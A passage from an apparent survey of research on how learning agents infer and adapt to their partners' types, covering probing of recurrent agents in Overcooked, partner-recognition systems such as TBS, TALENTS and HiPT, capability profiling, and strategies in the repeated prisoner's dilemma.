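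Chirra and colleagues did not test the kitchen policies with people, but in the card game Hanabi they paired coding agents' policies with a bot that follows conventions written by human players. Without being told about those conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's policies averaged 14.9 points with the bot, compared with 19.5 with one another. One of these policies gives less weight to its interpretation of its partner's hints after a card it had inferred to be playable turns out not to be, and stops using that interpretation after a second failure. This limits the damage from a misunderstanding, but the policy does not learn what the partner's hints mean. When the instructions included a description of the conventions, the average with the bot rose to 20.3.

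## Looking for partner models inside recurrent agents

Whatever a trained network has learned about its partner is in its hidden state, so researchers have to look for it indirectly instead of reading it, as they can with the coding agents' programs. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) did this to find out whether an ordinary recurrent agent forms a model of its partner simply from working with many different ones.

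The agent was a gated recurrent unit, a common type of recurrent network, with 128 numbers in its hidden state and no extra prediction task like the one in Cross-Environment Co-Play. It earned a reward for each soup delivered. For the first 5 million of its 15 million training timesteps, it also earned a shrinking bonus for putting onions in the pot and starting to cook.

### Partners with two speeds

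Each partner combined two ready-made networks. One prepared soup by putting ingredients into the pot, and the other served it by fetching a bowl, filling it and delivering it. The experimenters made partners differ by setting how many timesteps each network waited between actions. Both delays came from the set 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 in training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in testing. Because 2 and 3 are in both sets, four of the 25 possible test combinations could also have come up in training.

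The agent could also set, at any timestep, which of the two subtasks its partner worked on, and the partner obeyed. Kitchen agents normally lack this action. The agent could tell from the state of the kitchen which subtask needed doing, but it could learn how fast this partner would do it only from experience with the partner.

Some invented figures show what this knowledge is worth. Suppose preparing a soup takes ten actions, serving it takes another ten, and each player keeps to one job. The agent waits two steps between actions, so either job takes it 30 steps. One partner waits one step when preparing and nine when serving, and another partner has the opposite profile. Each partner therefore needs 20 steps for its better job and 100 for its worse one. If the two players work in parallel, the slower one sets the pace. In 400 timesteps, a team whose partner has the right job makes 400/30,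 or about 13 soups, while a team whose partner has the wrong job makes 4. An agent that always tells its partner to prepare averages

(13.3 + 4) / 2 ≈ 8.7 soups,

while an agent that works out each partner's better job makes 13.3 with both.

Suppose the agent never has to wait. It can do all 20 actions alone in 20 steps, which is as fast as the team would be with the partner in its better job, so it gains nothing by finding out which job that is. Mon-Williams and colleagues saw something similar. With a wait shorter than two steps, their agent settled on a policy that did not depend on the partner's properties, and with a longer wait it struggled to learn the task. They therefore fixed the wait at two steps. They mention this only briefly and give no scores, but it is a clear case of the same kind of agent becoming type-invariant or not depending on how much it needed its partner's help.

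### Reading a hidden state with a linear probe

To look for the partners' speeds in the agent's memory, the researchers used linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. If h is the list of numbers in the hidden state, the probe calculates a score for each possible speed k,

score(k) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₂₈h₁₂₈ + constant,

with a separate set of weights w for each speed, and picks the speed with the highest score. The experimenter fits the weights on games where the true speed is known and then tests the probe on other games. Fitting the probe does not change the agent. If the probe does better than chance, the hidden state contains information about the speed, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

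Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier might compute the answer itself. Even a simple probe may pick up information already obvious in the agent's input. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, guarded against this by fitting a second set of probes to the raw picture of the game. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Probes of its hidden state predicted its future moves far better than probes of the picture did, so the network must have computed some of this information.

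Mon-Williams and colleagues compared their probes with a weaker baseline, a probe fitted to random numbers. This baseline measures how well guessing would do, but not how much the visible state of the kitchen reveals about the partner's speed. They also gave each probe the average of all hidden states from the start of the game up to time t, instead of the hidden state at t. Averaging could give the probe information that the agent itself never had. For example, a unit might be active only while a finished soup sits in the pot, and keep no memory of it afterwards. Soups sit longer when the partner serves slowly, so the unit's average activity would reveal the partner's serving speed, even though its activity at any one moment would not. The average activity of a memoryless network might reveal the speed in the same way, so probing one would have been a useful check.

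### Three agents, 46 partners

The main comparison involved three recurrent agents: one trained with varied partners whose subtasks it could assign, one trained with a single partner, and one trained with varied partners but with no control over what they did. Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded the agents' hidden states while they played with 46 partners in five small kitchens, with 20 games for each combination. They fitted the probes to 16 of the 20 games and tested them on the other four.

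| Partners in training | Could the agent assign subtasks? | How accurately probes recovered the partners' speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | Yes | Most accurately |
| One | Yes | Less accurately |
| Varied | No | Least accurately |

At the start of a game, the probes did no better than the random baseline. Their accuracy rose for all three agents as the game went on.

The single-partner agent had never met partners of different speeds, so training cannot have taught it to tell them apart, yet the probes recovered a good deal about their speeds. Some of what a probe finds must therefore come from how games unfold differently with fast and slow partners. The agent with both varied partners and influence encoded more about speed than the single-partner agent did, and that difference is better evidence of a learned partner model than its probe accuracy alone.

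The agent trained with varied partners it could not influence encoded less about them than the agent trained with only one. This suggests that diversity alone is not enough to produce a partner model. Training with many kinds of partner seems to have made the first agent's hidden state less sensitive to the differences between them.

Work on recurrent agents that play alone suggests a possible reason. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained agents in tasks such as a T-shaped maze, where a signal at the start indicates which way to turn at the end. They then added hidden quantities that drifted at random and did not affect the best action. As training went on, the agents' hidden states contained more information about the maze and less about the irrelevant quantities. Something similar could have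 happened in the kitchen. A partner's speed may be close to irrelevant to an agent that cannot redirect its partner, since the agent can see what needs doing and do it. Training with many speeds would then teach the network to filter speed out. With only one speed in training, there is no variation to filter, so the network's hidden state would still respond to differences it never encountered. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not test this explanation, and Lambrechts and colleagues used a different learning algorithm.

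Removing the agent's influence also changed what it could observe. An agent with influence can try its partner on both subtasks and compare. For the agent without influence, the experimenters switched the partner's subtask once, halfway through, so that the agent would see both. If the switch came in the middle of each game, the agent had no evidence about the partner's speed on the second subtask until then. The low probe accuracy may therefore partly reflect missing evidence, as well as the lack of a reason to remember it. Showing both agents the same recorded games would separate the two causes.

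The probe results are also limited because the same 46 partners appeared in both the fitting games and the test games. A probe could therefore do well partly by learning patterns specific to each partner. Leaving some partners out of the fitting would have shown whether the hidden state represents speed on a common scale that also applies to new partners. The speeds reserved for testing allow only 25 combinations, so some of the 46 partners must have come from elsewhere, presumably from training.

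### What the agent told its partners to do

If the agent has a partner model and uses it, partners should spend more time on the job they do better. Mon-Williams and colleagues tested this with eight combinations of preparing and serving speeds. The faster a partner was at preparing relative to serving, the more of the game it spent preparing. This relationship was stronger for the agent trained with varied partners than for the single-partner agent or a memoryless one, and it also produced the most soup.

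This finding is evidence about behaviour, which the probes cannot provide. It is also hard to explain as a simple reaction to the state of the kitchen. If an agent always assigned the most urgent job, finished soups would pile up behind a slow server, and the agent would keep that partner serving for longer. Its partners would then spend more time on the jobs they were bad at, but the researchers found the opposite.

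The comparison is still indirect because the researchers, unlike Zhang and colleagues, did not hold the state of the kitchen fixed. The memoryless agent's weaker result suggests that memory helped with the assignments, but memory might have helped in other ways too. The agents tested were also the best of five training runs in each kitchen, so the results show that training can produce this behaviour but not how often it does.

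### Changing the partner halfway through

A stricter test is to change the partner during the game without telling the agent or resetting its memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained another agent for this in 600-timestep games. In half of the training games, the partner changed at a random moment between 30% and 70% of the way through. In the test games, the agent began with a partner that prepared quickly and served slowly. At step 300, a partner that prepared slowly and served quickly replaced it.

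In all three kitchens tested, the rate of soup production rose to a steady level, dropped at the switch and then rose again. The assignments also changed, with partners on average spending most of the first half preparing and most of the second half serving. The agent could have restored output by doing more of the work itself, but the change in assignments shows that it had started to use its partner differently.

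An agent that assigned preparation first and serving later in every game would produce the same pattern. But training would not have favoured this habit, because half the training games had no switch and the others had it at unpredictable times. The researchers also released videos of switches in both directions. Average assignments for the reverse switch and for games with no switch would show whether the agent has this habit.

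Training with switches probably matters because a learner that expects its partner to stay the same will be slow to adjust when the partner changes. In the corridor, suppose a partner steps left five times and is then replaced by a right-favouring partner that steps right every time. A Bayesian learner that assumes partners never change needs five right steps to cancel out the five left ones, and a sixth before it switches sides. A learner that assumes a 5% chance of a change before each meeting switches after two. After the five left steps, it assigns a probability of about 0.06 to the next partner favouring right. The first right step raises this to 0.35, and the second raises it to 0.84.

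To see how the agent's memory changed, the researchers used UMAP, which plots lists of many numbers as points on a flat map and tries to keep similar lists close together. The average hidden states from before the switch were roughly where those from games with an unchanging fast preparer were, and the ones from after the switch were near those from games with an unchanging fast server. This agrees with the behaviour, although much of the kitchen's visible activity must also have changed at the switch.

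### Agents that could not see their partners

The third experiment used blind agents, which received only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. They could not see the partner, the pots or the food on the counters.

The partners were also different. All of them only prepared ingredients, so the agent could not assign them another job. They differed from one another in how often they acted at random instead of sensibly, not in speed. The test used six new partners, three of which acted at random at most 10% of the time and three at least 90%.

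| Blind agent | Average soups per game |
|---|---|
| Memory, trained with varied partners | 9.43 |
| Memory, trained with one partner | 5.8 |
| No memory | 1.08 |

A blind agent can learn about its partner from the results of its own actions. If it takes an empty bowl to the pot and gets soup, someone has been filling the pot. If the bowl stays empty, the partner may be incompetent, and the agent should fetch onions itself. The agent has to remember these results because its current input doesn't show them.

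Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner modelling emerged in these agents too, but the scores are weak evidence for it. A blind agent without memory can hardly keep track of the cooking with any partner, so the gap between 1.08 and 9.43 is little evidence of partner modelling. The gap between 5.8 and 9.43 shows that varied training helped, but it may have done so by teaching the agent to do every job itself. That strategy would be type-invariant and would work tolerably with both competent and hopeless partners. Separate figures for how often the agent fetched onions with each group of partners would test this.

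The reward an agent earns does not reliably show what its recurrent network has stored. Allchin (2026) found this with a much simpler task in *When Does Reward Teach State?*. The agents had to steer a small hidden machine into a winning state, and they could always work out its current state from the symbols they had seen. One machine, for example, only tracked whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Gated recurrent units tracked such states perfectly when training supplied the right answers, but often did not when they learned from reward alone. In one large class of machines, probes failed to recover the state in 86 of 103 cases. Most of the agents in those 86 cases also earned little reward, but a few earned high rewards without encoding the state.

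If the blind agents did adapt to their partners, they did so without being able to assign subtasks. That would not contradict the main comparison, because a blind agent's best action may still depend on its partner. The agent has to decide how much of the preparation to do without seeing whether its partner has done it. Control over the partner would then be only one thing that makes recognizing the partner useful. This fits the rule that an agent needs to distinguish only those partners who call for different responses.

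### From decoding to use

The probes and the UMAP plots show that the hidden state contains information about the partner. The assignments, and their reversal after the switch, show that the agent treats partners differently. Mon-Williams and colleagues did not show that the information the probes recover guides the assignments. To show that, an experimenter has to change the information and see whether the agent's actions change with it.

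A network can contain information that hardly affects what it does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a language model will answer "true" or "false". They broke the model's activity down into thousands of features. When they removed features that the probe relied on and that the model's answer was also sensitive to, about 11% of the answers changed, averaged over five runs. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found that a language model's estimate of its conversation partner's expertise could be decoded from its early layers, but affected its output only from later ones.

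A small experiment with game-playing agents had a similar result. In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, two agents had to reach separate goals through three narrow corridors without colliding, and neither was given the other's goal. A probe of one agent's hidden state predicted which corridor its partner was heading for, with an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) that rose from 0.34 at the start to 0.90 by the fifth step. The experimenter then added the probe's direction for a particular corridor to the hidden state, to make the agent act as if its partner were going there. This slightly changed the probabilities of the agent's next action but not its route. The agent may still have used information about its partner, since the direction that best predicts the partner's goal need not be the one that the rest of the network responds to.

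Other interventions have worked. Bush and colleagues steered their Sokoban agent into carrying out different plans by altering the ones they had decoded from it. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, rewarded pairs of recurrent agents for touching their targets within two steps of each other. Some units were active when both agents were near their targets, and others when one agent had arrived but its partner was still far away. Removing the first kind cut the number of touches by 73%, and removing the second kind made the agents touch too early and miss more often. Removing the same number of random units had little effect. These units encoded where the partner was, which the agents could see, so the result is about reacting to a partner, not recognising its type. The same method would work for type,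 though.

Mon-Williams and colleagues propose starting a game with the hidden state from the end of an earlier one, to see whether the agent adapts faster to a partner it has met before. An experimenter could adapt this by using the hidden state from a game with a different partner. If the agent uses that state to assign jobs, it should begin by giving a fast server the preparation, then correct itself as it observes the partner. If it assigns jobs correctly from the start, the transplanted state was not guiding it.

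### A setting that favours recognition

The study used one game, with kitchens no larger than five cells by five. In the experiments with probes, partners differed only in speed, which ranged from acting at every step to waiting ten steps between actions. Such large differences show up quickly and in almost everything a partner does. But a habit such as carrying onions clockwise appears only in certain situations, and an agent may need to see those situations several times before telling the habit from chance. The study offers no evidence that a plain recurrent agent would learn to recognise partners by their conventions.

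The power to assign subtasks also made it unusually valuable for the agent to recognize its partner. To choose which subtask to assign, the agent mainly needed to know the partner's hidden speeds, and the partner always obeyed at once because all the partners were programs. A person chooses what to do next, and another cook can influence that choice only indirectly, perhaps by leaving onions within reach or standing at the pot with a bowl. The agents in the main comparison had either complete control over their partner's job or none, so it is not known how much influence an agent needs before it starts to remember who its partner is.

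## Agents built to infer the partner's type

A recurrent agent may learn to track its partner without any part designed for that purpose, but its training doesn't guarantee this. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that an agent trained with a whole pool of partners often settles on a static policy that works reasonably well with everyone. An adaptive policy would earn more, but they think it is harder to learn because the agent has to master several strategies and remember enough about its partner to choose among them. Training can get stuck on the static policy because it is a local optimum, meaning that no small change to it raises the reward.

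They illustrate the problem with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, one agent, Alice, sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. The other, Bob, guesses the number, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. Either can bail out of a round for 0 points, and Bob learns the true number after each round. If all 24 ways of matching signals to numbers are equally common among Alices, a Bob without memory guesses right a quarter of the time. It loses half a point per guess on average, so its best policy is to bail out of every round and score 0. A Bob with memory can bail out the first time it sees each of three signals, work out the fourth by elimination, and score about 13.

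A varied pool therefore gives Bob a strong incentive to remember. In the experiment, however, a single Bob trained with all the Alices did about as well as a system that recognised Alice's code and picked a matching specialist only when the pool was small. As the pool grew, the single Bob fell behind.

### Choosing from a set of specialists

Ghosh and colleagues had built a system of this kind, AdaptPool, in 2019. It stores a best response for each of many partner types, infers the current partner's type from its actions, and plays the response stored for the nearest type. They tested it in a grid with two kinds of fruit, which partners liked or disliked to different degrees. The best fixed policies avoided both fruits, so they never helped partners who wanted them. AdaptPool did much better than these policies in the worst case, and a finer-grained set of stored types improved it further.

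Ni and colleagues' system, Theory of Mind-based Best Response Selection (TBS), does not need a list of types in advance. "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to infer what others believe and intend. TBS starts with ten pairs of agents, each trained together with its own random bonuses for events such as picking up a plate. It then measures how well the pairs get on after swapping partners:

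similarity(A, B) = (scores after swapping partners) / (scores with their own partners).

If two pairs score 200 and 160, then 90 each after swapping partners, their similarity is 180/360, or 0.5. A clustering algorithm groups similar pairs and chooses the number of groups, which was three in a kitchen called Large Room. TBS then trains one specialist for each group. This grouping is close to Lauffer and colleagues' rule that only differences that call for different responses matter. But a low score after a swap can also mean that the agents lack practice in each other's situations, as Gessler and colleagues found, so some groups may not reflect incompatible conventions.

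To recognise a new partner, TBS uses recurrent networks that predict the partner's next high-level action, such as putting an onion in a particular pot. It trains one network per group on only that group's games, and a general network on all of them. TBS must choose a specialist before it sees the partner's next action, so it compares each group network's prediction with the general network's. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and adds up each group's divergence since the game began. If the general network gives an action a probability of 0.8, a group network that gives it 0.7 adds about 0.03 to its group's total, and one that gives it 0.2 adds about 0.83. TBS starts with a random specialist, then at every timestep chooses the specialist for the group with the lowest total.

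Ni and colleagues tested TBS with ten unfamiliar agents in seven kitchens. TBS matched or beat a single agent trained with the whole partner pool in six of the kitchens when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when their view was restricted. They also varied the pool from 5 to 75 partners in Counter Circuit. Both methods improved as the pool grew, but TBS improved more.

### Recognition or extra training?

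If two systems are otherwise equal and the one with a recogniser scores higher with the same pool, plain training must have left useful information about the partners unused. Here the systems also differed in how long they trained. In the settings that Ni and colleagues list, each specialist trained for 40 million timesteps, and the single agent trained for the same number across the whole pool. The single agent therefore had about 4 million timesteps per partner, while a specialist with a third of the pool had about 12 million. TBS also had several times as many policies, plus the prediction networks.

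It is also unclear whether the single agent had a memory. Ni and colleagues describe the prediction networks as recurrent, but they define a policy as a function of the current observation. If the single agent had no memory, it was type-invariant by construction, and we can't infer from its lower score whether training would have taught it to use one.

The ablations, in which the experimenters removed or restricted one part of the system, keep more factors constant. Scores fell when they removed the selection module. This shows that the choice of specialist matters, but a randomly chosen specialist is a poor substitute for a generalist. In a better test, the experimenters varied how much of the game TBS could use to choose a specialist, from the latest timestep to all 400, and kept the specialists and prediction networks the same. Scores generally rose as the record got longer. A longer record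 also makes the choice steadier, but scores fell when the experimenters made TBS choose less often, so steadiness alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The partner's earlier behaviour evidently contained useful information, though one recurrent agent with the same total training might also have learned to use it.

### One policy with adjustments

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, a method that trains one policy and adjusts it to the partner's type. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* followed in November 2025 with a fuller account. The kitchens are harder than the originals, with two recipes, three cooking stations and a time limit on orders. The agent chooses among 27 high-level actions.

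Like GAMMA, TALENTS trains a variational autoencoder on games between pool members. Its autoencoder compresses 50 timesteps of play into eight numbers that help to predict the next 50 actions. K-means then sorts these compressed stretches of play into K clusters, assigning each to the nearest cluster centre. The developers choose K by silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own cluster and far from the others. In one kitchen the best K was 11. TALENTS groups partners by how they behave, whereas TBS groups them by who works well with whom, so TALENTS may separate partners who call for the same response.

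During training, the decoder generates a partner from a randomly chosen cluster, and the agent receives the cluster's label. For each action, the network computes

score(action) = score from the current state + adjustment for the cluster,

and converts the scores into probabilities. If two actions are equally likely, an adjustment of 1 in favour of one raises its share from 50% to 73%. The adjustment is the same in every state, so a label can make the agent generally keener to wash plates, for instance, but cannot add a preference that applies only in certain situations.

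The developers had first tried giving the network the cluster's description as an ordinary input, which allows more flexible responses. The agent's behavior then varied less between partners, and it scored lower. This supports Ni and colleagues' argument about local optima, because the agent made less use of the partner's type even though it did not have to infer it.

With a new partner, TALENTS begins with equal weights on all K clusters. After each of the partner's actions, it calculates the probability p that each cluster's decoder had given that action. Leaving aside a cap on the size of the update, the published settings give

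new weight = 0.6 × (old weight × p^0.2, rescaled so that all weights sum to 1) + 0.4/K.

The last term is the "fixed share", which keeps every cluster under consideration in case the partner changes strategy. Suppose two clusters start with equal weights and assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to the action the partner took. The better cluster's weight is 54% before the fixed share is applied and 52% after. The agent then uses that cluster's adjustments, because it always uses those of the leading cluster, however small the lead.

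TALENTS works like the corridor learner that allowed for a change of partner, but it forgets much faster. Each update keeps about 60% of a cluster's lead, so only about 8% of the original lead remains after five updates. With these settings, TALENTS tracks its partner's recent behavior more than any lasting habit. When the developers swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version without the fixed share kept its old estimate of the partner's type and scored lower in the second half.

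### What the latent strategies added

The developers tested TALENTS with 12 unfamiliar agents that had learned to favour or avoid particular jobs. The table compares TALENTS with GAMMA and with a single best response to the pool. It covers two pools, one from fictitious co-play and one of agents with job preferences like those of the test partners.

| Training pool and method | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination | Ring |
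|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play, TALENTS | 710 | 636 | 34 | 596 |
| Fictitious co-play, GAMMA | 617 | 538 | 38 | 395 |
| Fictitious co-play, single best response | 427 | 366 | 56 | 289 |
| Job preferences, TALENTS | 842 | 643 | 57 | 648 |
| Job preferences, GAMMA | 574 | 513 | 48 | 388 |
| Job preferences, single best response | 470 | 454 | 79 | 640 |

In the Ring kitchen, TALENTS scored twice as high as the single best response when both used the fictitious co-play pool. With the other pool, the two scored about the same, so better-chosen partners closed the gap without a component to infer the partner's type. In Forced Coordination, the single best response did best with both pools. The developers suggest that in this kitchen TALENTS trained too much with incompetent generated partners, and so earned too little reward to learn from.

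The baseline's score also differed widely between the two accounts of the method. Averaged over three kinds of pool, the baseline, a single best response, scored 90 in the Ring kitchen in July and 422 in November, while TALENTS went from 547 to 604. The pools had changed somewhat in between, but such a large shift makes the baseline an uncertain measure of what recognition adds.

A test of different cluster counts in the Open kitchen is more informative. With only one cluster, the agent has no partner types to tell apart, so it makes the same adjustments for everyone.

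| Number of clusters | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 651 | 702 | 620 | 741 | 866 | 725 | 649 |

The one-cluster version outscored every agent trained as a single best response in that kitchen, so a good part of TALENTS's advantage came from something other than recognizing the partner's type, probably the generated partners or the way training chose among them. Using eleven clusters added another 215 points, but using four or sixteen did no better than using one, which suggests that a poor division into types can cancel the benefit. The number of clusters also changes which partners the decoder generates, so this comparison does not completely isolate the effect of recognition.

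Another method in the November account, PACE, rewards an agent for actions that help it identify its partner. It averaged 313 points in preliminary tests, compared with 344 for the single best response and 606 for TALENTS. The developers think PACE needs several games to form its beliefs, so the beliefs form too late to help in a single game.

TALENTS also scored significantly higher than the other two methods when paired with people. Each of 119 participants played one four-minute game with each method, and they rated TALENTS as more fluent and trustworthy than the single best response.

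### A manager that picks the response

Both systems described so far sort partners into groups before training responses to them. Loo, Gong and Meghjani (2023), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration*, left the sorting to reinforcement learning. In their method, HiPT, a high-level policy called the manager picks one of four to six sub-policies, which then controls the agent for 20 to 40 timesteps. The two levels share a recurrent network, so the manager can in principle use the partner's past behaviour. The manager also receives an "influence reward" when the chosen sub-policy acts differently from the average of all the sub-policies, which discourages them from becoming copies of one another.

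Loo and colleagues trained a fictitious co-play agent with the same 16 partners, and HiPT outscored it in all five original kitchens. In a test with 72 people, HiPT also scored 19 points more per game. However, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo got a different result when they repeated the comparison with a new pool of partners in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026). The table gives average scores with unfamiliar agents in both studies.

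| Kitchen | 2023, fictitious co-play | 2023, HiPT | 2026, fictitious co-play | 2026, HiPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 173 | 175 | 138 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 257 | 267 | 91 | 86 |
| Coordination Ring | 117 | 129 | 84 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | 69 | 76 | 37 | 36 |
| Counter Circuit | 66 | 106 | 51 | 38 |

Ahmad and colleagues trained every method for 10 million timesteps, a hundredth of the training HiPT had in 2023, so HiPT may just need more training. They attribute its poor result to "skill collapse", in which the sub-policies end up behaving alike. Loo and colleagues' own ablation is consistent with this explanation. Without the influence reward, HiPT's score in Counter Circuit fell from 106 to 55, below the 66 scored by the agent without a manager.

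Ahmad and colleagues directly rewarded the sub-policies for acting differently from one another, and their agent beat both earlier methods in all five kitchens. But different sub-policies may not correspond to different partners. One might fetch onions and another deliver soup, with the manager switching between them as the cooking progresses, whoever the partner is. The researchers show that each sub-policy produces a recognisable pattern of actions, and they describe cases where these patterns fit what a person was doing. A same-state comparison like Zhang and colleagues' would show whether the manager recognises partners.

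### A profile that outlasts the game

TBS and TALENTS start every game with no information about the partner, even one they have just played with. Their categories also come from agents trained in one kitchen, so a label learned there would mean nothing in another. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues instead build a profile of an individual that carries over to new tasks. The profile is a list of yes-or-no answers about what the partner can do, such as chop vegetables or pick things up in the bedroom.

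After each task, their method draws 500 possible profiles at random. For each one, a planner simulates how the two players would have done the task if that profile were true. The method keeps the profiles whose simulated games resemble the real one and adds them to those kept from earlier tasks. If 45 of 60 kept profiles include "can deliver", the estimated probability of that ability is 0.75, and any ability above 0.5 counts as present. The planner then uses the resulting profile to divide up the next task. The method doesn't require training with a pool of partners.

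In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the estimates had almost no errors after five tasks. The simulated human could overrule the robot's choices, and these corrections fell from about 75% of actions to under 30% with a highly capable partner and under 5% with a less capable one. In a version of Overcooked with ten abilities, about a fifth of the estimates were still wrong after five tasks, but the agent gave its partner fewer jobs the partner could not do, including in four tasks it had not learned from. Corrections hardly fell for two of the three partner types, because several plans worked equally well and the agent could not tell from a partner's abilities which plan the partner would choose.

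People were harder to profile. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 15 participants playing under the same three sets of restrictions. The original method rejected almost every profile, because people rarely played as the planner predicted. A second version simulated up to 50 different games per profile and accepted the profile if any of them matched. This cut the share of wrong answers from 49%, 75% and 46% to 29%, 39% and 27%. For the first and third sets, an agent that always answered that the player had all ten abilities would have done almost as well, with about 30% of its answers wrong, because those sets each removed only three abilities.

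A lasting profile of a partner helps most at the start of a game, when the agent has no evidence from the current game. In the corridor, remembering a single step the partner took in an earlier game would help the first time they pass. To use that memory, the agent has to recognise the partner, by name or face. It can then draw on a record of that individual's behaviour rather than an expectation about a group.

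A mistake in the profile can also mislead the agent for longer than a mistaken guess that it discards when the game ends. A person who never picks up tomatoes may be unable to, or may just prefer onions. An agent that mistakes the preference for an inability will plan every later task around a limit that doesn't exist. Real limits can also change. When Tisnikar and colleagues changed a simulated partner's abilities after five tasks, the method gradually dropped its old conclusions, and the share of wrong answers fell to about 10%.

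## A prisoner's dilemma pool of fixed strategies and learners

The cooks in the kitchen games share one reward, so an agent that recognises its partner's habits usually raises both players' scores. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the players' interests conflict. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and then see what the other did. The table gives the points for one round, with the agent's first.

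| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each act of cooperation takes 1 point from the player and gives the other player 2. The agent therefore earns 1 point more in any round by defecting, whatever the partner does in that round. In a single-round game, defection would be the best response to every partner. But Weis and colleagues' agents played 100 rounds with each partner, so a partner could reward or punish the agent's earlier moves, and the best response depended on how that partner reacted.

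### The price of finding out

Suppose half of all partners cooperate in every round. The other half play tit-for-tat: they cooperate in the first round and then copy the agent's previous move. An agent that always cooperates earns 100 points with either type. An agent that always defects earns 200 with an unconditional cooperator. With a tit-for-tat player it earns 2 points in the first round and nothing afterwards, so its average is (200 + 2) / 2 = 101.

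The two types behave identically for as long as the agent cooperates, so the agent has to defect to tell them apart. Suppose it defects in round 1, cooperates in round 2 and sees whether its partner retaliates. A tit-for-tat player defects in round 2, and the agent cooperates from then on, earning

2 − 1 + 98 × 1 = 99.

An unconditional cooperator does not retaliate, and the agent defects for the rest of the game, earning

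2 + 1 + 98 × 2 = 199.

The average is 149, almost half as much again as either simple policy earns. The table also shows what each partner earns.

| Agent's policy | Agent, with cooperator | Agent, with tit-for-tat | Agent's average | Cooperator earns | Tit-for-tat earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always defect | 200 | 2 | 101 | −100 | −1 |
| Defect once, then decide | 199 | 99 | 149 | −98 | 99 |

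When the agent recognises the unconditional cooperator, the cooperator earns −98 instead of the 100 it would get from an agent that always cooperates, and the pair's combined score falls from 200 to 101. The tit-for-tat player loses only 1 point, because the agent learns that exploiting it would not raise the agent's own score.

An agent can score 149 while remembering only the last round, so that score does not prove that it remembers anything more about its partner. For example, it could defect in round 1, defect again whenever it has just defected against a cooperating partner, and otherwise cooperate. It would earn 200 with the unconditional cooperator and 98 with the tit-for-tat player, an average of 149. The last round is enough because its result soon differs between the two types.

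Whether an agent should defect first depends on the pool. In this example, defecting first beats constant cooperation if more than one partner in a hundred is an unconditional cooperator. But some partners might never forgive a defection. With one such partner, an agent that defects once and then tries to cooperate earns about 0 instead of 100, which cancels the gain from one unconditional cooperator.

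Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies to score well against a collection of more than 170 others, many of them classics from the research literature. No strategy could identify its opponent by a label. The top scorers never defected first, but they retaliated quickly. The best of them looked up each move in a table using the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two, so an opponent's opening moves could still affect its response much later in the game. It averaged 2.96 points per round, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points.

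### Half fixed strategies, half learners

In Weis and colleagues' study, each learning agent played half of its training games with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The experimenters drew all five at random between 0 and 1. The agents received nothing that identified their partners, so they could judge a partner only by its moves.

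Most random strategies give the agent little reason to cooperate. Suppose a partner reacts only to the agent's last move, cooperating with probability a after the agent cooperates and b after it defects. Each time the agent cooperates, it loses 1 point and raises the partner's chance of cooperating next by a − b, which is worth 2 × (a − b) points to the agent. Before the last round, the agent therefore gains by cooperating only if a − b is more than one half. If a and b are random numbers between 0 and 1, this holds for one partner in eight. The strategies in the study also reacted to their own last move, so the exact share would differ, but the agent still has to find the minority of partners who reciprocate enough to be worth cooperating with.

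The agents used the same type and size of recurrent network as the kitchen agents in the probing experiments. Weis and colleagues trained it with two algorithms. One, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard model-free method, meaning the agent does not learn to predict the game. A2C makes a move more likely if it was followed by more reward than the agent expected.

The other algorithm, predictive policy improvement (PPI), is the researchers' own. It first trains the network on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies to predict each player's next move and the reward. To choose a move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds, and then sets

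P(move) proportional to (predicted probability of making that move) × exp(0.01 × estimated return).

If two moves are equally likely and one is expected to earn 10 points more, the probability of choosing that move rises only to about 52.5%. The network then learns to predict this slightly improved play, and the process repeats. Over 30 phases, each with 20,000 new games, these small shifts can add up to a very different policy.

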